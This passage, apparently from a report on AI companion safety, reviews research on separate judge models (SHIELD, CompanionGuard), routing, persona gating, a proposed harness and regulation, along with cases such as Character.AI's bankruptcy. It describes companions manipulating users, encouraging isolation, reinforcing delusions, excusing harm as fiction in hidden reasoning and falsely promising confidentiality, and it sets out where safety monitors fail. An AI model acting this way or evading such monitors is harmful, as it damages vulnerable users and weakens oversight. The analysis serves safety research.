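Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran the same models with and without a persona, and found that the persona made them answer more harmful questions early in a conversation. This happened with every type of harmful question except those about discrimination. The gap was smaller in larger models but remained significant even in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simulated users were calm, so the study can't show whether a persona also makes a model worse at noticing that someone like Ines is in trouble.

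Adding a run without the card to a test like CompanionEval would be easy, but the results would be hard to interpret. The simulated user responds to what the companion writes, so the two conversations would diverge after the first reply. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their comparison of instructions and suggest replaying fixed conversations instead. DelusionEval already works that way, so researchers could give a model the same real messages with and without Marek's card and compare the replies one by one.

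## Would a second model or a separate judge help?

A second model can catch some of a companion's risky replies, but the ones researchers have tested miss many of them and raise a lot of false alarms. One supervising model flagged 59% of the problematic replies. Another, trained specifically on companions' failures, caught about 74% but also flagged 27% of the acceptable replies. Neither test measured whether the supervision left users better off.

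### Why separate the judge from the character?

The software could pass each of Marek's replies to a second model before Ines sees it. That model's only task would be to decide whether the reply could harm her. It would have no character card, no jealousy to portray and no eight-month romance to keep consistent.

A separate judge might correct a failure that Aquilina and colleagues found in weaker models, which often recognised a user's distress when told to assess it but still didn't suggest help. If the judge flags distress, ordinary software can require the next reply to address it. The outcome then depends less on how the model playing Marek weighs Ines's distress against staying in character. A judge with no part in the story may also be less likely to excuse a harmful line as fiction, as one Qwen model did in its hidden reasoning about a deluded user.

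A company can also test a separate judge on conversations that people have already labelled, and can make it stricter or replace it without changing how Marek talks. Unlike activation capping, a judge doesn't need access to the companion model's activations, so a company that rents its model could add a judge.

### Where a separate judge could fail

The judge reads the same one-sided conversation as the companion. If Ines never mentions that she hasn't left her flat for a week, neither model can take it into account. The judge also has no better way of telling whether a dark message is a confession or part of a story. If both run on the same underlying model, the judge will probably miss the same things. OLMo, for example, still missed most delusional messages when Aquilina and colleagues had it assess them in a separate step.

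Slow change is especially hard to catch. Ines's first cancelled evening with Ana is nothing to worry about, and the second probably isn't either. A judge that reads one exchange at a time could approve every reply while Ines loses her friends. Giving the judge months of conversation would cost more and might not help, because the models that Moore, Mock and colleagues tested discouraged self-harm less often when given longer histories.

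A judge can also interrupt at a bad moment. Someone who has just described suicidal thoughts for the first time might take a sudden stock warning to mean they should have kept quiet. The warning could hurt them in the same way that Replika's careless question hurt the man whose wife had cheated on him.

Detection also doesn't help if it leads to no action. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages while the conversation continued. OpenAI has acknowledged a different problem, which is that its filters sometimes failed to block content because the classifier underestimated how serious it was.

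### SHIELD

Most guard models look for openly dangerous content, such as instructions for self-harm. Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, tried to catch unhealthy relationships earlier. The researchers, most of them at Zurich's psychiatric university hospital, built a supervisor called SHIELD, which looks for five kinds of problem:

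- emotional over-attachment, where the companion claims real feelings, encourages dependence or presents itself as irreplaceable
- consent and boundary violations, including poor responses to inappropriate advances
- unethical role-play, such as simulated abuse, coercion or crime
- manipulative engagement, where the companion uses guilt or other pressure to prolong the conversation
- reinforcement of isolation, where it discourages human relationships or approves of withdrawal

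SHIELD is an ordinary language model with special instructions, so it needs no training of its own. It reads the user's message and the companion's reply, then produces either a fixed "no intervention" marker or a short warning for the user. If Marek told Ines that Ana never deserved her, SHIELD might add a note about the value of keeping friends. The design diagram suggests that Ines would see both the reply and the warning.

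To test SHIELD, the researchers had language models write 100 prompts. Ninety were split equally among the five problems, with some designed to provoke a bad reply and others raising emotional topics in a healthy way. The other ten were technical questions. Five models were given every prompt, which produced 498 one-message conversations after two technical failures. A team member with experience as a psychotherapist judged 64 of the replies inappropriate.

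SHIELD flagged 38 of those 64 (59.4%) and wrongly flagged 22 of the 433 appropriate replies it processed (5.1%). Before SHIELD, 10% to 16% of each model's replies were inappropriate. Counting only those that SHIELD missed, the range was 3% to 8%. The reduction was 50% for GPT-4.1, 79% for the small Gemma 3 1B and between those figures for the other three models.

Those reductions hold only if a reply stops being a problem once SHIELD flags it. No users took part, so the test can't show whether anyone would heed the warnings. It also can't show whether SHIELD catches problems early in a relationship, which is its main purpose, because every conversation had only one message and one reply. Ben-Zion and colleagues acknowledge that limitation and add that people might switch off a supervisor that is annoyingly slow.

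SHIELD caught 59.4% of the bad replies when its instructions fully defined the five problems, but 29.7% when they only named them. The shorter instructions also roughly halved false alarms. Llama Scout, the model used for the main results, did better than Claude Sonnet 4, which caught 45.3%. Llama Guard 4, a model built to detect unsafe content, caught none. A company with a standard safety filter may therefore have no protection against a companion that encourages isolation.

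### CompanionGuard

Liao and colleagues trained a guard model, CompanionGuard, on conversations in which companions had failed CompanionEval, a test the researchers had built themselves. If a long conversation that ends badly is labelled "unsafe" as a whole, a guard may learn to flag the harmless opening too. The researchers therefore looked for the point at which each conversation went wrong.

For every failed conversation, the judge in CompanionEval had listed the replies that showed the harmful behaviour. The researchers used the earliest of these to make two training examples. The first ended with the companion's previous reply and carried the label "safe". The second ended with the harmful reply and carried the label "unsafe", along with one of the 13 kinds of harm. They discarded the rest of the conversation. If the companion's first reply was harmful, they used only the unsafe example.

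Suppose Marek comforts Ines in his first reply, teases her in his second and tells her to drop Ana in his third. The guard would train on the conversation up to the teasing as a safe example and the conversation up to the advice as an unsafe one. From many such pairs, it can learn what changes when a conversation becomes unsafe.

This method produced 17,703 examples. The researchers used 16,846 to adapt an existing guard, Llama Guard 3, and kept 857 for testing. The training took about half an hour on eight powerful processors. Training on the same number of whole conversations produced a guard that wrongly flagged 45.9% of the safe examples. Stopping at the first bad reply cut that to 27.1%.

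The headline result is a macro-F1 score of 68.31. To calculate it, one first takes each kind of harm separately and works out precision (the share of the guard's labels that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that it finds). F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test contains 50 controlling replies. A guard labels 40 replies as controlling, and 30 of those labels are right. Its precision is 0.75 (30/40), its recall is 0.6 (30/50), and its F1 is about 0.67. A guard that flags everything would have low precision, and one that flags only the most obvious case would have low recall, so neither would get a high F1.

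Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all the classes, multiplied here by 100. CompanionGuard has 14 classes, the 13 harms and "safe". Each counts equally, so a guard that does well on common harms but misses rare ones scores poorly. Binary F1 in the table measures only the simpler task of detecting unsafe replies. All five models received the same list of 13 harms.

| Model | Accuracy | Binary F1 | Macro-F1 |
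|---|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 73.51 | 77.46 | 68.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.01 | 78.33 | 57.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.38 | 78.61 | 55.87 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 59.63 | 58.51 | 37.36 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 46.67 | 26.41 | 20.20 |

CompanionGuard's macro-F1 is 30.95 points higher than that of gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, the best of the general guard models. But two general-purpose models with no special training scored slightly higher on binary F1. CompanionGuard's main advantage is therefore in identifying the type of harm. This can help a company choose a response, since a controlling boyfriend and a suicidal user need different ones. CompanionGuard is also small, so running it on every reply should cost less than running a larger model.

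CompanionGuard's F1 scores varied widely by type of harm: 78.12 for control, 46.15 for manipulation and 24.00 for disregard, which includes brushing off a user's feelings. It might therefore detect Marek ordering Ines to stay at home but miss him ignoring how tired she is.

The false alarms would be a serious problem in a live product. If a guard wrongly flags 27% of safe replies, and each mistake is independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten safe replies is 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or about 96%. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary conversations, because the safe examples in the test are harder to judge. They come from just before a companion failed, when the simulated user was already pushing for a bad reply.

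Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy also shows how hard live judging is. The model had produced the test labels with access to whole conversations and the specific harm to look for. When it had to judge the latest reply against all 13 harms, without the later turns, it agreed with those labels only 72% of the time.

CompanionGuard scored even lower on real conversations. Its macro-F1 was 19.11 on CompanionHarm, a collection of 1,391 companion dialogues, and 41.52 on 2,123 Replika conversations that users had shared on Reddit. Both scores were higher than those of Llama Guard 3 without the extra training, so some of what CompanionGuard learned from simulated users carried over. But a company shouldn't expect a score of 68 on its own users' conversations, which may also be far longer than the seven turns in the training material.

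### How much should an alert count?

As with signs of overreliance, most alerts about a rare danger will be false even if the detector is good. Suppose a company checks a million conversations and the user is at risk in 0.15% of them. The detector catches 90% of those cases and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User at risk | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
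| User not at risk | 19,970 | 978,530 | 998,500 |
| Total | 21,320 | 978,680 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 21,320 alerts (about 6%) are correct. These numbers are invented, but the 0.15% matches OpenAI's weekly estimate for signs of suicidal planning or intent. That estimate counts users, not conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

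The same arithmetic applies to SHIELD. In its test, about 13% of the replies were inappropriate, and 63% of the flags were right. If only 1% of the replies had been inappropriate, about 11% of the flags would have been right at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

Catching more of the real cases would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct above 6%. Even a detector that found all 1,500 real cases would be right in only 7% of its alerts, because false alarms would still outnumber real cases. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise the share from 6% to about 57%.

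When 94% of alerts are false, the first response should be gentle and easy to carry out or reverse. Marek could ask Ines directly how she is doing, or the software could have the model rewrite a reply that belittles Ana. Nearly 20,000 people would get a kind question they didn't need, which would do little harm. Calling the police, telling a parent or locking the account on the same evidence would harm thousands of people who were in no danger, and might teach them to hide their feelings next time.

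A second check could supply the stronger evidence needed for stronger action. Suppose another model reviews the 21,320 alerts, confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. That leaves 1,215 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so 55% of the confirmed alerts are right. The second check would probably do worse than this, because both models read the same words and the same dark joke could fool them both. Human reviewers may understand the joke, but at five minutes per alert, reading all 21,320 would take nearly 1,800 hours.

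An average of 6% also combines very different alerts. A user who writes that they have just taken an overdose needs an immediate response, while one sad message about a break-up may need only a kind reply. A detector that rated its confidence and the severity of the danger would let the company treat these cases differently. SHIELD gives no confidence ratings, which Ben-Zion and colleagues list as a limitation. Dependence builds up slowly, so it makes more sense to wait for a pattern, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

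The detector also misses 150 people at risk. Their only protection is whatever the companion model detects by itself, so adding a judge doesn't remove the need for a careful companion.

### Sending the conversation to another model

A company can also have a different model write the reply when a conversation becomes sensitive. OpenAI announced this approach for ChatGPT in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025). It described a router, software that chooses a model according to the conversation. When the system detected signs such as acute distress, the router would send the conversation to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's reason was that its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, followed safety guidelines more consistently.

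Some users attached to GPT-4o reacted strongly when the test began that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router worked message by message and that each switch was temporary. ChatGPT would identify the active model if asked. The Decoder pointed out that Turley spoke of "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than the acute distress in the original announcement.

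Switching models mid-chat is more disruptive in a companion than in an assistant. Ines might confide in Marek, get a reply that sounds like someone else, and then find Marek back in the next message as if nothing had happened. The app could avoid this by giving the safer model Marek's character card, but then one model, though a better one, would again be both character and judge.

OpenAI soon stopped relying on a separate reasoning model for these conversations. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 3 October 2025 made GPT-5 Instant, the faster everyday model, as good as the reasoning model at handling distress. The router then began sending sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant so that users would get help sooner.

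Later that month, OpenAI reported improvements over the August version of GPT-5. It estimated that replies falling short of its standards in live use had become 65% less common in conversations about both severe mental health symptoms and suicide, and about 80% less common in conversations showing emotional reliance on the chatbot. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies, though they agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of judgements.

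Those figures are of little use for judging the effect of routing. The company credits most of the improvement to retraining the model, and for suicide it credits the new model and additional safeguards together. It published no comparison with the router switched off.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that in December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts the number affected in the hundreds of millions. Their default became GPT-5.2 Instant, so the same model would normally help them with recipes and respond to them in a crisis.

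OpenAI has since separated out another part of the job, remembering signs of danger. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model trained for safety reasoning writes about earlier conversations. The company keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If a user says on Monday that they want to die and on Thursday asks an innocent-looking question about medicines, the note can change how ChatGPT interprets the question.

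The notes partly address the objection that a judge misses slow change. In OpenAI's internal tests of risk that emerged across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell how many unsafe replies remained. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

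The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations. The system covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it would not record Ines's cancelled evenings with Ana, although the same method could in principle track them.

### Choosing when the persona applies

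Another option is to keep one model but use the persona only when it helps. Hu and colleagues built a system called PRISM to do this with the expert personas they had tested. The model writes questions suited to each of 12 personas and answers every question twice, once with the persona and once without. It then compares the two answers twice, reversing their order the second time in case it favours whichever comes first. The persona's answer wins only if the model prefers it both times.

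The researchers use the winning answers to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the model answer as if it had the persona's description. They also train a gate, which looks at each new question and estimates whether the persona would help:

g(x) = σ(W · h(x))

Here h(x) is the model's activations after its first layer, W is a set of learned weights, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If g(x) is at least 0.5, the adapter switches on. Otherwise, the ordinary model answers.

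In tests on a small Qwen model, PRISM's gate switched the adapter on for about 6% of factual exam questions and for 73% to 78% of harmful requests. Accuracy on the exam stayed at 71.7%, whereas using an expert persona for every question lowered it to 69.0%. PRISM raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 60.3% to 63.7%, about half as much as using expert personas throughout, which raised it to 67.3%.

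A companion could use a similar gate to drop Marek's manner for factual questions, but Ines's question about her friends would again be hard to sort. PRISM's gate learned from the model's own preferences between answers, not from what was good for a user. A companion's gate would need examples in which staying in character had hurt someone, and PRISM's training contained no companion characters.

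*Disentangling Intent from Role* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to make the same safety decision whatever persona it has.

### A harness around the model

Namvarpour and colleagues propose moving much more than the judging out of the model. In their "companion harness", the model still writes the words, but surrounding software controls what it remembers, which role it may play, when a safety check runs and how the user can leave. Engineers already build similar harnesses for AI agents that use tools. The researchers would design one for relationships, so that a company can inspect and change these decisions without retraining the model.

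For example, if Ines tells Marek that Ana only sees her out of pity, a harness could note that Ines said this on a bad night and wasn't sure, and give the model that note along with the memory. Ines could also read, correct or delete the note.

The harness would handle the persona similarly. It would combine Marek's character card with limits that the card can't override, such as a ban on making Ines feel guilty for seeing friends. It would then check each draft against those limits before she saw it. It could also choose between kinds of conversation, including casual chat, role-play, emotional support and referral to a person. A line can be good fiction and bad advice, and choosing the kind of conversation might help with that if the software could tell which kind Ines was having.

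Leaving would no longer depend on the character's feelings. Ines could pause Marek without losing anything, reset part of their history, or move chosen memories to a different model. If Marek begged her to stay when she said goodbye, a check could catch the line before she read it. Such a check seems one of the more achievable parts of the plan, because farewells are fairly easy to recognise and De Freitas and colleagues have already catalogued the manipulative replies.

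The harness would catch subtler dangers only as well as its detectors do. Namvarpour and colleagues describe it as a way to coordinate existing safety tools rather than a new tool, and give SHIELD as an example of a possible component. A harness that relied on SHIELD would still miss about four in ten of the bad replies in SHIELD's own test.

The researchers haven't built or tested the harness. They also warn that giving users more control could backfire, because people who own and curate a shared history may become more attached to it. Someone who can move Marek from one app to another may find it easier to switch companies but harder to stop using the companion altogether.

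### A second model or just a second look?

Adding a judge gives the system a different model, new instructions that don't mention the character, and an extra check for mistakes. If most of the benefit comes from the instructions or the extra check, a company could get it by running the same model twice.

SHIELD's results give a small hint that this might work. In the main test, the supervisor ran on Llama Scout, which was also one of the five models being supervised. It flagged six of Llama Scout's ten inappropriate replies (60%) and 32 of the 54 from the other models (59%), so Llama Scout showed no obvious tendency to overlook its own mistakes when given separate instructions. But ten replies are far too few to settle the matter, and the researchers don't describe giving any of the models a character to play.

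None of these studies compares a single-model companion with one that has the same character and underlying model but a separate judge. The tests of SHIELD and CompanionGuard measured how well a judge labels replies, and OpenAI changed its models and its routing at around the same time. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest running the same companion with their harness, without it, and with a general-purpose harness. They would measure lost benefits as well as harms, because a judge that made Marek safer by interrupting him every evening could also take away the comfort Ines came for.

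## What have companies changed, and at what cost?

Since late 2024, AI companion companies have introduced age checks, reminders, crisis referrals and reports to parents. Character.AI went furthest, ending open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. Companies have published little evidence that these measures prevent harm, and most apply only to minors, so an adult like Ines would see hardly any of them. The restrictions also lead some users to grieve for a companion that has changed or gone, and others to move to apps with weaker protections.

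### What the safeguards do

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi to explain how they had protected children between July and September 2025. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, none of the four had a robust way to check users' ages. They relied on app-store ratings, the age users gave at sign-up, or both. Chai took no action even against users it found to be below its minimum age.

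The table shows what the companies told eSafety about self-harm and safety staff.

| Service | Directed users to help after detecting self-harm | Safety staff | Confirmed user reports about self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Yes | 37 | 642 |
| Chai | No | 6.5 | 28 |
| Nomi | No | None dedicated | 2 |
| Chub AI | No | None dedicated | Not covered by its terms |

Character.AI is the largest of the four companies, so its higher number of reports doesn't mean it was the most dangerous.

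In a crisis referral, software detects a sign of self-harm in the user's message, and the app then shows a helpline or another source of support. When Chai flagged a message as inappropriate, it switched to a model trained to tell the user so. This separated the judgement from the character, but someone who had just written about wanting to die could have received a rebuke instead of a helpline number. Chai has since told the regulator that it redirects messages linked to certain harms.

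The Raine case suggests that even a well-written referral may not change the rest of the conversation. A company can easily count how often it shows a helpline number, but it can't tell from that count whether anyone rang it.

Break reminders only reach people who chat long enough to trigger them. Character.AI notified under-18s after an hour on the service, and ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions since August 2025. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), the developer of OpenCharacter, a small role-play platform, says its average user spends about 30 minutes a day on it and its top 1% spend three to four hours. If other apps are similar, a reminder after an hour would miss the typical user, and one after three hours would miss almost everyone.

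A reminder that the character is artificial could help someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, but it would do little for users who already know this and still feel guilty about leaving. The reminder should also come from the app rather than the character, because if Marek tells Ines that he is only software, she may take it as a sad moment in their story.

Companies have limited romantic chat mainly for teenagers. Schwartz reported an early version of this limit in *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. By 2025, Character.AI's under-18 service had a separate model with extra safeguards, stricter filters and a narrower choice of characters. But a 14-year-old who claimed to be 18 when signing up could get the adult version.

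Adults have memory controls too. ChatGPT, for example, lets users read and delete what it has saved about them, or turn memory off. Stored memories can make a model more sycophantic, so Ines might get a more honest answer from Marek if she deleted a note that Ana pities her, though she might remain just as attached to him.

Some companies also inform someone other than the user. In March 2025, Character.AI introduced a weekly report for parents (THE Journal, *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns*, 2025). It gives the child's average daily time on the service, the characters they talk to most and the time spent with each, but not the conversations. A parent could learn that their daughter spends two hours a day with a jealous boyfriend character, but not that the character is telling her to drop her friends.

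OpenAI's parental controls, launched in September 2025, alert a parent when the company's reviewers see signs of acute distress. The company has also described a version for adults, in which ChatGPT could contact someone the user had chosen in advance. An alert can bring help from someone who knows the user, but it can also expose a teenager whose distress is about that parent. Adults can avoid that problem by choosing the contact themselves, but only if they do so before the crisis.

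### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It would first limit them to two hours a day, then reduce the limit over the following weeks, according to Fortune (2025). The change affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users.

The company's explanation, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), mentioned concern about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The company made this concession after spending a year improving its filters. A filter can stop a character from describing self-harm, but it does little to help a teenager who gives up sleep and friends to talk to a polite character.

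Teenagers could still make videos and play Stories. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, describes Stories as guided narratives in which users' decisions affect the plot. A guided story gives a lonely teenager fewer chances to confide in a character, so the model has less to judge. But some teenagers found confiding in a character helpful, and guided stories take that away.

Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that Character.AI combined an in-house model with outside tools such as Persona to identify users under 18. The company told eSafety that it had introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026, so a self-declared age may have been the main barrier there for the first few weeks.

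Meetali Jain, whose organisation Tech Justice Law represented Sewell Setzer's mother, was sceptical. Watwe reports in *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that Jain complained the company hadn't explained what its new entertainment for minors would involve. Jain expected the next lawsuits to focus on harm to adults. The ban must have reduced the time its characters spent with teenagers the company identified as minors. Whether those teenagers are better off is unknown, because some may have taken up the same habit elsewhere.

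### The bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company attributed its cash shortage to high costs, potential liability from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) also describes the company's heavy cash losses. The ban may have added to the losses by taking the main feature away from a tenth of users, but it is unclear by how much.

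Users learned of the filing from a company blog post, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The company said the service would close if no suitable buyer came forward, and explained how users could download their data, delete their accounts and find support.

The main asset was the app, including its users' conversations. The first bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company set up in Delaware on 13 November, one day before Character.AI selected its $10 million offer. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the judge would let the bid open the auction only if Character.AI revealed who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

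Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the planned sale of Character.AI users' private chats. The Oregon attorney general's office set out the case against it in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). The sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and the buyer would have had no duty to delete a user's data on request. Character.AI's draft contract for bidders left out all nine privacy conditions the states had requested in October, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

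Some of the most sensitive data came from the company's own safety work. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chats would come with the risk scores Character.AI had assigned to flagged users. These scores might help the company protect someone in a crisis, but anyone else who obtained them could use them to find vulnerable people. Any company that monitors its users for signs of danger creates similar records, so it should decide early how long to keep them and what happens to them if the company fails.

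*Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a character that posed as a therapist when consumer groups tested it and told the user, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The line would be natural for a therapist in a story, but the model had no power to keep the promise, and a user deciding how much to confide could easily have believed it.

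Character.AI announced the results of the auction on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate licence to some of the company's intellectual property, and some of its legal claims, for $20 million.

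As of 5 December, the court had not approved either sale. In November, the judge only allowed Smirks and Pangs to act as the opening bidder. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete the sales around the end of the month. A second company, Immersive Holdings, can buy the app if the deal with Smirks and Pangs fails.

Character.AI also promises in its announcement not to transfer under-18s' accounts, or data associated with them, to the buyer. If the court holds the company to this, the promise will answer a large part of the states' objection. But the company can withhold only the accounts it knows belong to minors. The account of a 15-year-old who signed up as 19 and got past the age check would go to the buyer with the adults' accounts.

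For adults, privacy conflicts with keeping the companion. The company says it is transferring their data so that they can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. If everything is transferred, Ines keeps Marek but the buyer gets her secrets. Deleting everything would prevent that but erase Marek. The company could let each user choose before the sale closes, but *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract would move the chats without asking users again. Users can delete their accounts before the transfer if they hear about the sale in time.

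### When a companion changes or disappears

The best-known case of a safeguard hurting users involved Replika. In February 2023, its maker, Luka, stopped Replika's characters from taking part in erotic role-play. Earlier that month, Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Partners that users had known for months suddenly changed the subject or turned them down. Many users described this as a bereavement, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide-prevention resources. In March, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

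De Freitas and other colleagues studied the reaction in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Users who felt their companion had become someone else were more likely to mourn it and to think less of the new version. Much of the evidence came from forum posts, which overrepresent the most upset users, but experiments also supported this explanation.

The way Luka made the change probably added to the hurt. The character kept its name, face and memories, so users heard a company policy as a rejection from their partner. If Marek's developer banned romance overnight, Ines could conclude that Marek had stopped loving her. She would at least have the right explanation if the app told her that the company had changed its rules and that she had done nothing wrong.

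OpenAI met a similar reaction when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. Users whose protests had led OpenAI to restore the model in August 2025 protested again. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, but ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, so that could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

It was also much more likely than newer OpenAI models to reinforce delusions, which was a good reason to retire it. Keeping it could have prolonged some users' delusions, and removing it took away a companion that others valued. Nobody has measured which effect was larger.

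### Where users go next

A user who loses a companion can look for another one. In June 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that small developers were recruiting people who had left Character.AI. Dennis Colley, who launched a companion app called HereHaven in January, said he was "totally trying to capitalise on it" and gave his core age range as roughly 16 to 25. Many of the apps required only a ticked box as proof of age. One popular character on these platforms was looking for a "perfect suicide partner".

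Privacy could be worse too. Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI in three weeks, told users that their conversations with their companion would stay private, but he could read all of them. He also set up automatic emails that drew on a user's last chat, such as one saying the companion missed them and asking whether their boss was still annoying them. These emails work like the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues studied, but they reach people who have already left.

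The report is good evidence that such apps target these users, but it doesn't show how many teenagers moved to them. Seewa had fewer than 400 users when the Bureau spoke to Campo, and developers may exaggerate their growth. Other teenagers may have stopped using companions. If most did, the ban could have reduced harm overall, even though some moved to worse apps.

Stricter rules can drive away companies as well as users. Chub AI blocked Australia completely in October 2025. Before that, it showed Australian users who searched for some characters a message suggesting they use a VPN, which hides a user's location. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania with his wife, told the Bureau that stronger age checks would only drive users away. That is an argument for applying the same rules to small apps as to large ones, though this is hard when one person can build an app in three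 weeks.

### A more gradual exit

Character.AI's daily limit was meant to phase out chats gradually, but a limit that is the same for everyone affects users at different times. Suppose Ines talks to Marek for 90 minutes a night. A two-hour limit wouldn't affect her. If it then dropped to one hour, she would lose a third of her usual time at once, while someone who chats for 20 minutes a night would notice nothing until the limit fell below that. A limit based on her own use could fall by 15 minutes a week and reach zero after six weeks.

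The developer would also need to keep Marek recognisable during those weeks, so that Ines doesn't lose him twice. The app should announce the date and the reason outside the story, and a separate check should block any reply in which Marek begs her to stay.

Ines should be able to save or delete her conversations, and perhaps reread them after the chat has ended. A user who relies on a companion like Marek may also need help filling the hours they spent with it, such as help arranging to see a friend or finding affordable counselling, since a helpline is meant for a crisis. Someone who shows signs of suicidal thoughts during the exit needs contact with a person, and the company could send a later message to check for distress that appears only after the last conversation.

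Researchers haven't tested this kind of exit. A gradual shutdown might make some people more attached or give them time to find a worse app. If a companion is encouraging self-harm, the company should stop it immediately and offer the user other support. Bankruptcy makes planning harder. Character.AI kept its service running and gave users several weeks' warning, but it couldn't tell them whether their characters would remain available. A company could prepare by setting aside money for an orderly closure while it is still solvent.

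### What the law requires

California and New York have passed laws specifically about AI companions. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer-service bots and some video game characters. The definition depends on what the system can do, so a general assistant may count as a companion even if its developer never marketed it as one.

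Under SB 243, an operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break, at least every three hours of continued chat. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for the minor or telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct, but the law doesn't ban romantic conversations.

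From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This will give the public figures it rarely gets, though a high number could mean either that operators detect crises well or that many users are in distress. A person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's companion law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users, including adults, that the companion isn't human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during a continuing one, though they need not repeat the opening notice more than once a day. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

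Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm through manipulative techniques or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. A companion that used guilt to isolate a disabled user might break that rule, but someone would have to show both the method and the actual or likely harm. Since August 2026, the Act has also required developers to make clear that people are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious.

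Australia relies more on controlling access. Most of its codes on age-restricted material took effect on 9 March 2026, and Chai told eSafety that, as of 8 March, it no longer offered free access in Australia. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Bureau that Britain's Online Safety Act can cover clearly harmful content but doesn't make sycophantic or addictive design illegal.

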